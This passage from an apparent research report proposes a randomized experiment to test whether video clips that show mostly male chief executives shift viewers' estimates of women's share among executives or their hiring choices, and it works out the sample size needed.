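None of the audits in the table measured viewers' beliefs before and after they watched the clips. Viewers labelled who appeared or judged quality and cultural accuracy. The experiment on job candidates described earlier did measure an effect on decisions, but it used still images of faces chosen for their attractiveness.

A direct experiment could randomly assign people to watch clips in which either nearly all the chief executives are men or half are women. They would then estimate the share of women among real chief executives, or choose between two job candidates. A third group would watch clips without people. Comparing this group with the one that saw nearly all men would show whether the skewed clips change beliefs or merely match what viewers already think.

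The effect may be small, so the experiment would need many participants. If 50% of people chose the female candidate after watching balanced clips and 45% did after watching skewed ones, the researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, making one choice each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing some participants single frames instead of clips would test whether movement adds to the effect. A null result from one short session would not rule out an effect on people who see such clips every day for months.
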